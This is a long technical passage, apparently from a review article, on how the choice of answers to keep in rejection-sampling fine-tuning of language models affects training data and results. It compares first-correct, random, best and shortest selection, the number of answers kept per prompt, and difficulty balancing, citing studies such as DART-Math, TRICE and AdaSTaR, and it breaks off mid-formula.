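The bias most likely to go unnoticed comes from taking the first of several parallel samples to finish. If all of them generate tokens at the same pace, the first correct answer to finish is also the shortest correct one. The three-strategy example then gives 6, 61 and 34% instead of the 67, 28 and 6% the developer expected. *The Virtues of Brevity* (Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect on purpose when answering questions, running five samples side by side and stopping the others when one finishes. On 400 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 got 85.0% right with single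 attempts and 89.0% with the shortest of five. The study did not train a model on the results, but its data suggest that a dataset of first finishers would contain fewer expressions of doubt than the model's correct answers usually do. In 67% of pairs of correct DeepSeek-R1 solutions to the same AIME problem, the longer solution had the higher density of words such as "maybe" and "wait".

Some programs may try a greedy answer before drawing any random ones. If the greedy answer is correct, it is the only one kept for that prompt. If the greedy answer in the example uses A, A gets 100% of the selections. Random draws matter only when the greedy answer fails, so the dataset contains the model's default style on easier prompts and the first random answer that was correct on harder ones.

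Raising the temperature after failures has a similar effect. Suppose the program makes four attempts at a low temperature and then four at a high one, and for simplicity that the success rates stay the same. A prompt with p = 0.9 reaches the high-temperature attempts once in 10,000 times, while a prompt with p = 0.02 reaches them 92% of the time. Difficulty and writing style therefore become linked in the training data. Adding a hint after failures has a larger effect because it also changes the prompt. STaR's rationalization does this, and Yin and colleagues also used it for one group of open-ended tasks in their RFT baseline. Once the hint is deleted, the answer is paired with a different prompt from the one that produced it.

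The last case is a model that sees its earlier failures. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) describes a pipeline that drew one response to each of 10,000 questions, and about half the responses were correct. The model then wrote three corrected versions of each wrong response with the failed attempt in view, and it also rephrased the correct responses. The pipeline kept about 6,000 of the sequences that ended in a right answer, including the initial response and the request to revise it. Because the failed attempt stays in the training text, the model learns to write the correction in the context where it originally wrote it. Removing the failed attempt and keeping only the correction would create the same mismatch as deleting a hint.

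### Has anyone compared first-correct with random-correct selection?

Literature searches in late 2026 found no study that trained one model on the first correct answer to each prompt and another on a random correct answer. The nearest comparisons test other selection rules. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) describes fine-tuning on all eligible correct answers, on the one that a verifier rated best and on a targeted mixture. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares the longest, shortest, most likely and least likely correct answers, but for a different training method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* leaves it to developers to settle by experiment whether to keep one completion per prompt.

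A direct test would probably not be very informative, because with independent draws the two rules produce datasets with exactly the same distribution. The expected difference between the trained models is therefore zero, and any measured difference is noise, which can be large. In the geometry experiments, training on all eligible answers gave 60.1% on easy and medium problems with one random seed and 55.7% with another. Even with the same weights, the score could shift by about three points depending on which problems the software processed together.

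Without training anything, a developer can use saved samples to check whether the draws are independent. If the first correct answers are noticeably shorter on average than the later correct answers to the same prompts, the order of sampling has introduced a bias, and picking at random from a complete batch would remove it.

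## How many correct answers should be kept for each prompt?

Keeping the first correct answer gives the same data on average as keeping a random one, but a developer with no preference about content still has to decide how many to keep. Keeping one answer per prompt takes less compute to train on and gives each solved problem equal weight. Keeping several can show the model different solutions to the same problem, but many of them may be near copies. Yuan and colleagues measured this trade-off in 2023.

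### Distinct solutions on GSM8K

Solutions in the GSM8K format mark each calculation with double angle brackets. Yuan and colleagues' program extracts these equations from a response, removes the spaces and joins them into one string. Two responses with the same string count as the same solution, whatever their wording. When a new response duplicates a stored one, the program keeps whichever differs more from the other stored solutions by Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another.

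Two solutions count as the same only if their calculations have the same order and brackets. One problem asks what Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour, and the program kept both 12 × 50 / 60 and 12 × (50 / 60). Yuan and colleagues wanted such variants because they thought a model trained on only one solution could hardly learn that the order of steps can change. Their count of distinct solutions therefore includes some that are mathematically equivalent.

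With 100 samples per problem, LLaMA-7B produced 53.3 correct responses on average but only 5.25 distinct ones, or about ten copies of each. LLaMA-33B produced 88.7 correct responses and 2.78 distinct ones, or about 32 copies of each. Both models had already trained on the human solutions to these problems. The larger one had memorized them more thoroughly, so its responses were more often correct but less varied. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the 33B model's distinct solutions to 4.77 per problem and lowered its correct responses to 82.4.

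Yuan and colleagues then varied the number of samples, k, and trained each model for three epochs (passes over the training set) on the human solutions plus the distinct solutions it had generated. The table shows percent accuracy on the GSM8K test.

| Samples per problem | Training examples (approx.) | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (human solutions only) | 7,400 | 35.9 | 41.6 | 43.0 | 50.0 |
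| 1 | 12,000 | 37.6 | 43.4 | 42.7 | 52.1 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 39.0 | 45.3 | 45.2 | 51.9 |
| 6 | 18,000 | 39.5 | 45.6 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| 12 | 22,000 | 41.6 | 45.3 | 48.0 | 53.1 |
| 25 | 28,000 | 40.9 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 52.6 |
| 50 | 35,000 | 40.7 | 47.0 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| 100 | 47,000 | 41.7 | 47.5 | 49.1 | 54.8 |
| 100, duplicates kept | 400,000 | 43.6 | 46.7 | 46.9 | 53.7 |

LLaMA-7B got nearly all of its gain from the first 12 samples. The other three models gained another one to two points between 12 and 100 samples. LLaMA-33B gained nothing from 100 samples of its own, scoring 54.5% with them and 54.6% with human solutions only.

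New solutions become harder to find as sampling goes on. From k = 12, each doubling of k gave LLaMA-7B about a third more distinct solutions. If that trend held, going from 5 distinct solutions per problem to 10 would take more than 500 samples. New problems improve accuracy more than new solutions to old ones. Doubling the number of human-solved problems from half of GSM8K to all of it raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 30.9% to 35.9%, while doubling k from 50 to 100 changed the four models' accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.0 points.

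### Variety or volume

A larger k makes the training set bigger as well as more varied. With the number of epochs fixed, the model trained on 100 samples per problem takes about four times as many training steps as the model trained on one. The run that kept duplicates partly separates the effects of size and variety. It used more than eight times as many examples as the deduplicated run and did worse for three of the four models, so past a certain point extra copies mostly add training compute.

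The results are less clear for smaller sets. Yuan and colleagues also trained LLaMA-7B on fractions of the set with duplicates. An eighth of it, about 50,000 examples, gave 41.1% accuracy, close to the 41.7% from 47,000 deduplicated examples. A sixteenth, about 25,000, gave 38.3%, whereas deduplicated sets of 22,000 and 28,000 gave 41.6% and 40.9%. At similar sizes, removing duplicates improved this one model's accuracy by roughly half a point to three points, but the figures were reported without error bars.

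Variety can also come from other models. Yuan and colleagues pooled samples from the four 7B and 13B models, 400 per problem in total, and found 12.84 distinct solutions per problem. Extending LLaMA-7B's trend to 400 samples gives about nine, so the models probably contributed different solutions. Training on the pool raised accuracy to 49.3% for LLaMA-7B, 50.3% for LLaMA2-7B, 52.1% for LLaMA-13B and 55.4% for LLaMA2-13B.

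Part of that gain may be distillation. LLaMA-7B, the weakest of the four, improved by 7.6 points over training on its own samples, while LLaMA2-13B, the strongest, improved by 0.6. A weak model would benefit from stronger models' answers even if those answers were no more varied than its own. Variety is the better explanation for LLaMA-33B, which rose from 54.6% to 56.5% even though it was stronger than all four contributors. LLaMA-65B did not improve with the pool (59.0%, against 59.3% with human solutions only).

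### Overfitting to one solution

Training a model many times on the same solution to each problem can make its answers less varied. In *Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions*, Ni, Inala and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-Neo models of 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters to solve word problems by writing short Python programs. They trained for 145 epochs on about 5,500 GSM8K problems, each with one reference program. Pass@1 generally improved during training, but pass@100 peaked early and then fell, because the models put so much probability on one program per problem that their 100 attempts differed too little.

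To fix this, they let the model add to its own training data. At each step, it wrote one new program for every problem in the batch. If the program gave the right answer and was not a trivial variant of a stored one, it joined a buffer for that problem, and later steps trained on the whole buffer. By the end, the small model had an average of only 1.76 correct programs per problem, including the reference, yet its pass@100 rose from 22.7% to 32.3%. Its pass@1 barely moved, from 7.4% to 7.6%. Adding partially correct programs, whose first steps compute the same values as a known solution, brought pass@100 to 35.0%.

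The result depended on how the loss combined the stored programs. Ni and colleagues got these figures by adding up −log π(y) over the buffer, so that each program y pulls equally hard. They also tried −log Σπ(y), the negative log of the total probability of all stored programs. Its gradient multiplies each program's pull by

π(y) / Σπ(y′),

where the sum runs over the buffer. A program that the model already prefers gets the strongest pull, becomes more likely and then gets an even larger share. With this loss, pass@100 was 23.7%, hardly better than with the reference program alone. The usual RFT loss is the additive one, so a developer who keeps several answers gets the better version by default.

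For this comparison, Ni and colleagues measured every pass@k at the point in training where pass@1 was best, which comes late. However, the extra solutions did not improve the highest pass@100 reached at any time in training, so they only slowed the loss of variety. A developer who mainly cares about pass@100 could get a similar benefit by stopping training early.

Ni and colleagues also report that performance fell sharply in preliminary tests when trivial variants stayed in the buffer. Duplicates did much less harm in Yuan and colleagues' GSM8K experiments. A plausible reason is that Ni and colleagues sampled from GPT-Neo during training, so a copy in the buffer made further copies more likely, whereas Yuan and colleagues drew all their samples before training.

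### The best program or a pool of several

*MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the graphics processor (GPU) maker Moore Threads, describes training models to write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a neural network's arithmetic. For each task, the model wrote several candidate kernels. A test system compiled them, compared their output with a reference on random inputs, checked that they did the computation themselves instead of calling ready-made functions, and measured their speed.

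In preliminary experiments, the team kept only the best verified kernel for each task. The entropy of the model's output, a measure of how uncertain it is about what to write next, fell to about a tenth of its earlier value as the model settled on a few templates. This was a problem because the next stage was reinforcement learning, which needs varied attempts to find better kernels.

The team then changed the rule and grouped the correct kernels for each task by code similarity and by design features, such as how they divide work among threads and whether they use shared memory. They took representatives from each group and kept four to eight kernels per task. In each epoch, the program drew one kernel at random from each task's pool.

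With the random draw, a pool of eight kernels takes no more training compute per epoch than a single kernel. Every task also keeps the same weight, however many correct kernels it has, because the expected update is the same as with the 1/K weighting described earlier. But the number of epochs limits the benefit, since in three epochs the model trains on at most three of a task's eight kernels.

The entropy figure may reflect both how many kernels the preliminary rule kept and how it chose them. The rule kept only the best kernel for each task, which in this field usually means the fastest, and picking by speed favors particular designs on every task. Cheng and colleagues did not report a run that kept one random or first-correct kernel per task, so their result can't separate the two effects.

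### Repeated passes and fresh draws

Even without any preference, training ten times on one answer differs from training once on each of ten answers. Let q be the distribution of the model's correct answers to a prompt. If every visit to the prompt brings a fresh draw from q, the average loss is

H(q) + KL(q ‖ π),

where H(q) is the entropy of q and π is the model in training. Training can't change H(q). It can only reduce the KL divergence, and once π equals q the updates cancel out on average. With one stored answer y, the loss is −log π(y), which has no such lower limit.

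In the earlier example, a prompt's correct answers used strategies A, B and C 67, 28 and 6% of the time. With fresh draws, the loss from the choice of strategy can't fall below 0.79 nats, which the model reaches by using all three in those proportions. If the developer stores only one answer, and it uses A, that loss can fall to zero, and the model then always uses A. A pool of eight different texts is between these two cases. The loss on the whole text can then fall no lower than log 8, or about 2.1 nats, which the model reaches by writing each of the eight equally often.

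When a model trains on its own answers, sampled at temperature 1, the amount it has to learn from a problem is the KL divergence from q to π. At the start of training this equals −log p, where p is the success rate. On a problem that the model solves 95% of the time, it is 0.05 nats per response. A written solution of a few hundred tokens has far more entropy, so the training loss on such a problem can drop by much more than 0.05 nats, but a drop that large comes mostly from memorizing particular texts.

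*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) tested repetition on Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The model already solved 94.7% of the test problems when it reasoned before answering, but it reasoned unprompted in only 39% of its responses. Sheikh trained three copies on the model's own correct solutions, each for 140 updates of 32 examples, and all three learned to reason every time. Sheikh then trained each copy further on data unrelated to mathematics, using either a full epoch of everyday instructions or one of two short stress tests at three times the learning rate. The table shows accuracy in percent on 221 competition problems.

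| Reasoning data | Right after training | After an epoch of instructions | After the instruction stress test | After the stress test with bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 579 problems, one solution each, seen about 8 times | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| 579 problems, a new solution at each visit | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| 4,480 problems, one solution each, seen once | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |

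The copies trained on 579 problems went through them equally often and in the same order, so the repeated text caused the difference. A test right after training would not have shown it.

The size of the loss depends on the number of training passes. After about one pass and after about three, the repeated-solution model had lost no more than about three points in either stress test. A developer who keeps one answer per prompt and trains for two or three passes may therefore avoid a large loss, although two other models lost a lot in one of the tests after only three passes.

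The size of the effect also varies widely. In repeats of the instruction stress test, the repeated-solution model lost between 12.6 and 61.1 points more than the model that saw each solution once. These runs continued training the same LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. When Sheikh merged the adapter into the model and started a new one, the epoch of instructions did not lower accuracy, but the repeated-solution model still lost 9.4 points more in the instruction stress test. Five updates of reasoning training restored nearly all the lost accuracy. On an artificial skill that the base model lacked, the model with fresh solutions lost the most in later training, so the advantage of fresh solutions may be limited to skills the model already has.

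Repetition can even help. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for the same number of updates, many epochs on a small set of long worked solutions gave substantially better results than fewer epochs on a larger set. This held across models and data sources, and the paper leaves the reason as an open question. Sheikh's results don't contradict this, because the damage appeared only when training continued on something else. Fresh solutions therefore look safer for a model that will go through another training stage, as most RFT models in current pipelines do.

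Experiments in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) are evidence for keeping several answers to the same problem when variety matters, rather than relying on variety across the dataset. A dataset with one answer per problem can still contain every strategy if many problems share the same ones. But when the training data spread different ways of reasoning across the dataset, the fine-tuned model increasingly concentrated on a few of them. When individual problems came with several ways of reasoning, the model largely kept its range. The same pattern appeared in a second model family, Olmo-7B.

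### A different input for each answer

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Diverse Responses with Prefix-Conditioned Supervised Fine-Tuning* that different answers to one prompt interfere with one another during training, because the model has to produce all of them from the same input. They say this can make its responses more alike. Their method gives each answer its own input by putting a different prefix before the prompt. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) describes these prefixes as random tokens. Fan and colleagues report average improvements of 5.3% in performance and 198.3% in response diversity.

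The loss function doesn't require such a separation, since its best fit to several answers is a mixture of them. Ni and colleagues also got more varied programs by training on several solutions per prompt. Of the model's samples, 30.5% were unique, compared with 20.8% when it trained on one solution. Any interference must therefore come from how training proceeds.

Fan and colleagues found that adding prefixes at sampling time helps even without training, so some of the gain may come from varying the input rather than from what the model learned. The method also did less well when other researchers tested it. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), which proposes a competing method, prefix-conditioned training on a model's own solutions changed pass@k at k = 100 and above by only 1.0, 2.5 and −2.4 points. No verifier had checked those solutions, so neither paper settles how well prefixes work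 for RFT.

### More answers or more problems

For a fixed number of training examples, a developer can choose between more problems and more answers per problem. A standard variance formula helps here. Suppose the training set has P prompts with K independent correct answers each. The noise in the average update is then

V_between / P + V_within / (P · K),

where V_between measures how much the ideal update differs from prompt to prompt, and V_within how much it differs between answers to the same prompt. Extra answers shrink only the part that contains V_within. If both variances are equal, going from one answer to four cuts the total by 37.5%, and even an unlimited number of answers would cut it by only 50%. Doubling the number of prompts, with one answer each, also cuts it by 50%. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026) likewise treats prompts and responses as separate statistical resources,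 and uses a random choice of K out of N responses as its unbiased baseline.

By this reasoning, a developer with plenty of checkable problems should add more problems before keeping more answers to each one. Keeping extra answers makes sense when problems are scarce or when the developer wants the model's answers to stay varied.

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) found that more answers per question help, but a stronger teacher model wrote those answers, so the finding is weak evidence about how many of its own answers a model should train on. A teacher's extra answers can contain methods that the student would rarely or never find by itself, while the extra answers a student samples in RFT often repeat what the dataset already has.

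The most direct comparison of small numbers of self-generated answers per problem found almost no effect on accuracy. In *Self-training Language Models for Arithmetic Reasoning*, Kadlčík and Štefánik (2024) drew 16 samples per problem from a 3-billion-parameter model, which gave them over 24,000 problems with at least one right and one wrong answer. They trained one model on a single correct solution per problem and another on two different ones. Using two solutions instead of one changed accuracy from 32.9% to 33.6% on Ape210K, the source of the training problems, and from 46.1% to 45.8% on GSM8K. Across six test sets, two solutions did slightly better on three and slightly worse on three, with overlapping confidence intervals on all six. With so many problems, the variance formula would predict little benefit from a second answer. The study measured only accuracy, so it could have missed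 the kind of gain that Ni and colleagues found at pass@100.

The effect of keeping more answers per prompt is harder to judge because training runs vary so much. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, the two runs that kept all eligible answers ended 4.4 points apart on easy and medium problems. A mixture targeted at particular problems scored 42.9% on hard problems in one run and 37.0% in another. The paper also describes a rule that keeps up to two answers for each easier problem and up to four for each hard one, chosen to differ in source and length. Models trained this way averaged 57.3% on easy and medium problems, between the two results for keeping all eligible answers.

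The gap between the two keep-all runs suggests a standard deviation of about three points, though two runs give only a rough estimate. With that much noise, an experiment would need nearly 40 training runs per rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of two points.

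## Which problems are over-represented, and which drop out?

Rejection sampling uses the collected problems very unevenly. If a program draws the same number of samples for every problem and keeps all the correct samples, most of the dataset comes from easy problems. Problems the model never solves add nothing, whichever selection rule the developer picks. A developer who wants more problems in the training set can therefore start with the ones already collected.

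In *Aryabhata*, Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma (2025) give counts that show both effects. They built a 7-billion-parameter model for the mathematics part of an Indian university entrance exam. They merged three existing models by averaging their weights, drew four samples from the merged model for each of about 130,000 questions, and counted the correct ones. The last three columns below follow from their counts.

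| Correct samples out of four | Questions | Share of questions | Examples under keep-all | Examples with one per question | Examples in their own mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67,247 | 52% | 80% | 68% | 29% |
| 3 | 12,643 | 10% | 11% | 13% | 41% |
| 2 | 9,066 | 7% | 5% | 9% | 20% |
| 1 | 9,647 | 7% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| 0 | 31,470 | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Keeping one answer per question triples the share of examples that come from questions solved only once. The easiest questions still supply 68% of the examples because there are so many of them. A looser cap, such as ReST-EM's limit of ten answers per question, changes the shares less. Rastogi and colleagues went further, keeping only a tenth of the samples from questions the model solved in all four attempts.

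No cap can recover the 31,470 questions that had no correct answers to keep. The model could probably solve many of them with more attempts, since a model with a 10% success rate on a question still fails four times in a row 66% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues saved these questions for a later reinforcement learning stage, where the number of samples per question could rise from 8 to 64.

### More draws for harder problems

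*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in MetaMathQA, a dataset for which GPT-3.5 wrote new solutions to the MATH training problems. Level 5, the hardest level, has the most problems in MATH but supplied only 10.5% of the solutions, and 51.1% of its problems had no new solution.

To correct this, they set a target number of correct answers for each problem instead of a fixed number of draws. In Uniform, the program keeps sampling until each problem has 40 correct answers. In Prop2Diff ("proportional to difficulty"), the target rises in proportion to the share of failed attempts, up to 192 for the hardest problems, and every problem gets at least one answer. Both versions stop at a maximum number of draws per problem.

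For a model that trains on its own samples, Uniform has the objective log p, because every problem supplies the same number of correct answers. Prop2Diff supplies a number proportional to 1 − p, so its weight on ∇p is

(1 − p)/p,

which is the derivative of log p − p. Uniform therefore gives a problem with p = 0.02 about 45 times the weight of one with p = 0.9, and Prop2Diff gives it 441 times the weight.

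The DART-Math experiments are filtered distillation, however, because a separate model, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, wrote all the answers. Tong and colleagues trained four other models on datasets of about 590,000 examples each. The table shows average percentage accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Trained model | Equal draws per problem | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
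| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The two weaker models gained 3 to 4.5 points and the two stronger ones about 1. Tong and colleagues suspect that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems and would gain more from new problems than from new answers. DeepSeekMath-7B, one of the stronger models, is the closest of the four to the model that wrote the answers, so its small gain is the table's best guide to what RFT might achieve. On GSM8K, the easiest of the six benchmarks, Prop2Diff lowered the accuracy of all four models by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

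Tong and colleagues also kept the same number of draws for every problem and added one answer for each problem that had none. This barely improved accuracy on MATH, and they conclude that hard problems need more than one answer. But when a dataset has dozens of answers to each easy problem, a single answer to a hard one has almost no influence on training. The test doesn't show how well one answer per problem would work if every problem had only one.

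Collecting a set number of correct answers per problem can take many draws. A problem with success rate p needs k/p draws on average to yield k correct answers, so 40 answers take about 44 draws at p = 0.9 and 2,000 at p = 0.02. With about five million draws, Uniform reached its target for 90% of the problems. The final datasets took about 150 million draws and 160 GPU-days, and reached their targets for more than 95%. Tong and colleagues think that stopping at 85 or 90% might have worked nearly as well.

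*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a schedule that needs far fewer draws. It draws two samples for every problem, ten more for each problem still unsolved, and then 100 more for each that remains. Problems with success rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02 take 2.1, 8.3 and 90 draws on average and yield 1.9, 2.5 and 1.8 correct answers. The three problems therefore end up with similar shares of the training data even if the developer keeps every correct sample, and the hardest one gets at least one correct answer 90% of the time. Giving all three problems 112 draws would take more than three times as many draws in total.

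### Dividing a fixed budget

If the total number of draws is fixed, the developer has to decide how to divide them among the problems. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces GVM-RAFT, which chooses the division that makes the training gradient least noisy. The method builds on the RAFT loop from 2023.

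In their derivation every prompt counts equally, and the program estimates its gradient from its correct samples. With n draws there are np of these on average, so the noise from that prompt is at most

G² / (n · p),

where G is the typical size of the gradient for a correct answer. Minimizing the sum of these terms for a fixed total number of draws gives n proportional to G/√p. With equal G, a prompt that the model solves a quarter as often gets twice as many draws.

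This formula would spend the most on prompts that the model can't solve at all, or whose answer key is wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore add a penalty for very low success rates. With the settings in their experiments, n is proportional to

G / √(p + 0.001/p).

If G is equal across prompts, a prompt's share of the draws is highest at a success rate of about 3% and falls towards zero below that. For example, three prompts with success rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02 would get 3.8, 6.6 and 13.6 of 24 draws. The expected numbers of correct answers are then 3.4, 2.0 and 0.27, compared with 7.2, 2.4 and 0.16 if each prompt gets eight draws.

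The program has to estimate p and G from a batch of trial draws, which limits how much it can help the hardest prompts. A prompt with p = 0.02 fails all eight trial draws 85% of the time, and the formula then gives it no further draws. With 32 trial draws, the chance of this falls to 52%. Yao and colleagues found that larger trial batches moved the budget towards harder prompts.

They tested the method on two Qwen2.5-Math models, drawing new samples throughout training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model converged in about half as many update steps as with equal draws when it used eight draws per prompt, and about a quarter as many when it used 32. Its average over five benchmarks rose from 36.4% to 39.6%. The 7-billion-parameter model also learned faster but finished at 49.1% with either method. These speed-ups are measured in update steps, so they exclude the computation used for the trial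 draws.

### Keeping an old answer when the new one fails

A problem that the model has solved once can stay in the training data even if the next attempt fails. TRICE, a method from Phan, Hoffman and colleagues' *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023), stores one correct piece of reasoning per question and uses it until the model produces another correct one.

Phan and colleagues treat the reasoning z as a hidden variable because the dataset contains only questions and answers. They sum the probabilities of all z that lead to the right answer, which gives the success rate p, and maximize log p.

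In their analysis, STaR approximately follows the gradient of p instead. A question that the model rarely solves then has little influence on training, and the model may stop improving on it. Greedy decoding makes this worse because the model can fail every time on a question that it would solve in three out of ten random attempts.

TRICE works as follows.

1. Sample one piece of reasoning for each question and store it. For some tasks the prompt includes the correct answer as a hint.
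2. At each training step, take a batch of questions and draw one new sample for each from the current model at temperature 1.
3. If the new sample is correct, store it in place of the old one. If it is wrong, keep the old one.
4. Train on the stored reasoning, skipping questions for which neither the old nor the new sample is correct.

This is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which reaches a target distribution through a series of small random updates. If the model were fixed, the distribution of each stored sample would converge to the distribution of correct answers, π(z)/p. In practice, the model changes while the samples are stored. A new sample replaces the old one every 1/p visits on average, so at p = 0.02 the model trains on the same text about 50 times in a row. TRICE therefore keeps hard questions in the dataset but introduces the repetition that Sheikh found risky. A refinement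 of step 4 also uses the wrong samples to reduce noise in the gradient.

Phan and colleagues tested TRICE with Google's PaLM 2-M on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, most of which had only 150 training questions in this experiment. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a block of input vectors placed before each question. The rejection-sampling baseline drew four fresh samples per question and averaged over the correct ones.

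| Method | BIG-Bench Hard accuracy | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K training questions with usable reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% | 80.2% |
| Rejection sampling, four draws | 64.6% | 77.9% | not reported |
| TRICE, basic | 67.8% | 72.8% | 98.9% |
| TRICE, with noise reduction | 72.8% | 74.7% | 98.8% |

STaR ended without usable reasoning for about 1,480 of the 7,473 GSM8K questions, and TRICE for fewer than 100. But neglect of hard questions can't explain most of STaR's deficit, because plain rejection sampling doesn't store reasoning from earlier rounds either and scored 24 points higher. Phan and colleagues also observed that STaR trained for so long on each set of reasoning that the model memorized it. Greedy decoding then returned the same reasoning in the next round. Drawing fresh samples seems to have mattered more on GSM8K than storing old ones.

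### Choosing which problems to attempt, and in what order

In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) counted how often STaR trained on each problem in a set of school science questions. Over ten rounds, it trained on some problems once or twice and on others 10 to 13 times. Across six datasets, 91% of the problems in the most-trained quarter and 72% of those in the least-trained quarter were still in the same quarter three rounds later.

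AdaSTaR queues problems by how long ago the model last attempted them, oldest first, and breaks ties by putting the problem with the lowest success rate at its last attempt first. It works through the queue until it has enough correct samples for the round. If it ordered problems by their last success instead, a weak model would keep returning to problems it can't solve.

A second mechanism keeps the problems easier while the model is weak. If the model's training accuracy in the current round is α, the program updates the records of only the first fraction α² of the problems it attempted. The rest, which tend to be easier, keep their old place near the front and soon come up again. They make up three quarters of the attempted problems at α = 0.5, but only about a fifth at α = 0.9.

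The main tests used Llama 3.2 3B, with Qwen 2.5 3B for GSM8K. AdaSTaR had the best accuracy on five of the six datasets and tied for the best on GSM8K. Its average accuracy was 77.8%, compared with 75.9% for the version of STaR it builds on. It used 58.6% less training compute on average than the most accurate other method on each dataset. Koh and colleagues report every method at its best round, so the savings in compute are more convincing than the smaller differences in accuracy.

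Without the second mechanism, average accuracy fell to 68.3%, and Koh and colleagues conclude that giving a weak model hard problems does harm. About three quarters of that fall comes from CLadder, a test of causal reasoning, where accuracy dropped from 95.6% to 52.4%. Several of the other methods also plateaued near 53% on CLadder. On the other five datasets, the version without the mechanism averaged 71.5%, against 72.2% for the STaR variant that AdaSTaR builds on, so harder problems alone brought no gain there and did little harm.

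Rastogi and colleagues instead order the training data, starting fine-tuning with questions the model had solved four times out of four, then moving on to those solved three times, twice and once. This changes when the model trains on each group, but not the group's share of the data. They say this makes early training more stable and improves results on harder problems. The finished model scored 86.0% and 90.2% on two sessions of the 2025 exam. Those scores also reflect the merging, the reinforcement learning and the cut in easy samples, and the paper reports no run with the same data in random order, so the benefit of the ordering is unknown.

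### Are the hardest problems worth the effort?

Sampling until an answer passes takes more compute, and it can also let flawed reasoning and wrong answers into the training data. A model that can't solve a problem will pass only by luck, and if the answer key is wrong, only wrong answers will pass. Koh and colleagues had GPT-4o check the reasoning behind correct answers and found 9% more flawed reasoning when training favored harder problems.

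Recent studies of other training methods differ on whether including hard problems helps. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on only level 1 to 3 problems did better on level 4 than one trained on all five levels. The smaller number of problems did not explain the gain, since a random subset of the same size did worse than the full set. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a model learning to formulate optimization problems did best when half of its training problems were hard, and worse when only a fifth were.

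The two results may be compatible, because "hard" means something different in each. The GRPO experiments use fixed difficulty levels, and level 5 problems can be far too hard for a small model. The self-play system updates its difficulty labels as the model improves, so its hard problems are more likely to stay solvable. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* also found that self-training helped most in categories where the base model's pass@1 was between 5% and 80%. On the hardest programming problems, pass@64 rose only from 2.0% to 2.4%.

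The closest 2026 test of balancing in RFT itself comes from chemistry. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models to predict the product of a chemical reaction. Both models first learned from the written reasoning of a larger model, Kimi K3. Each then generated eight answers for each of 40,000 training reactions and trained on its own correct ones.

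| | 8B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions never solved in eight draws | 48.2% | 2.8% |
| Reactions solved one to seven times | 51.5% | 31.7% |
| Reactions solved every time | 0.3% | 65.5% |
| Test accuracy before RFT | 31.0% | 79.0% |
| Test accuracy after RFT | 38.9% | 79.3% |

The 8B model trained on all its correct answers except the longest, with no balancing, and gained 7.9 points. Easy problems could hardly dominate its dataset, because there were almost no reactions it solved on every attempt. The dataset had few examples of reactions that form a new ring of a type common in drugs, because the model almost never found the right product for them, and further self-training did not change that. The 27B model had learned from the same Kimi K3 reasoning and already got 42.7% of these reactions right before RFT, so the smaller model probably needed more ability, and sampling more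 answers would have helped little.

The 27B model had the opposite problem. Keeping every correct answer would have drawn about 76% of its examples from reactions that it solved every time. Aneesh and colleagues kept one or two answers for each of those and every correct answer for the partly solved ones, which cut the easy share to 33%. They also added the bare answer for reactions that the model had never solved. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points, which is within the noise. They chose this mix after trying several others, so rebalancing the same samples differently would probably not have helped much. Aneesh and colleagues suggest checking how much of the training set a model still fails before running another round, which can be measured from the first batch of samples.

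## What happens when the shortest, likeliest or best-judged correct answer is kept?

Keeping only the correct answer that is shortest, most likely or judged best adds a preference beyond correctness to the training data, and every further round strengthens that preference. By contrast, balancing the training set changes how much each problem counts, but the answers to each problem can still be a fair sample of the model's correct answers.

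### How strong is the preference?

Take a prompt with K correct samples, and let S(ℓ) be the share of the model's correct answers that are longer than ℓ tokens. The shortest of the K samples is longer than ℓ only if all K are, which happens with probability S(ℓ)^K. (This is how the shortest-answer rule cut strategy A from 67% to 6% in the earlier example.) Suppose that fine-tuning reproduces this distribution exactly and that every round has K correct samples to choose from. After t rounds, the probability is

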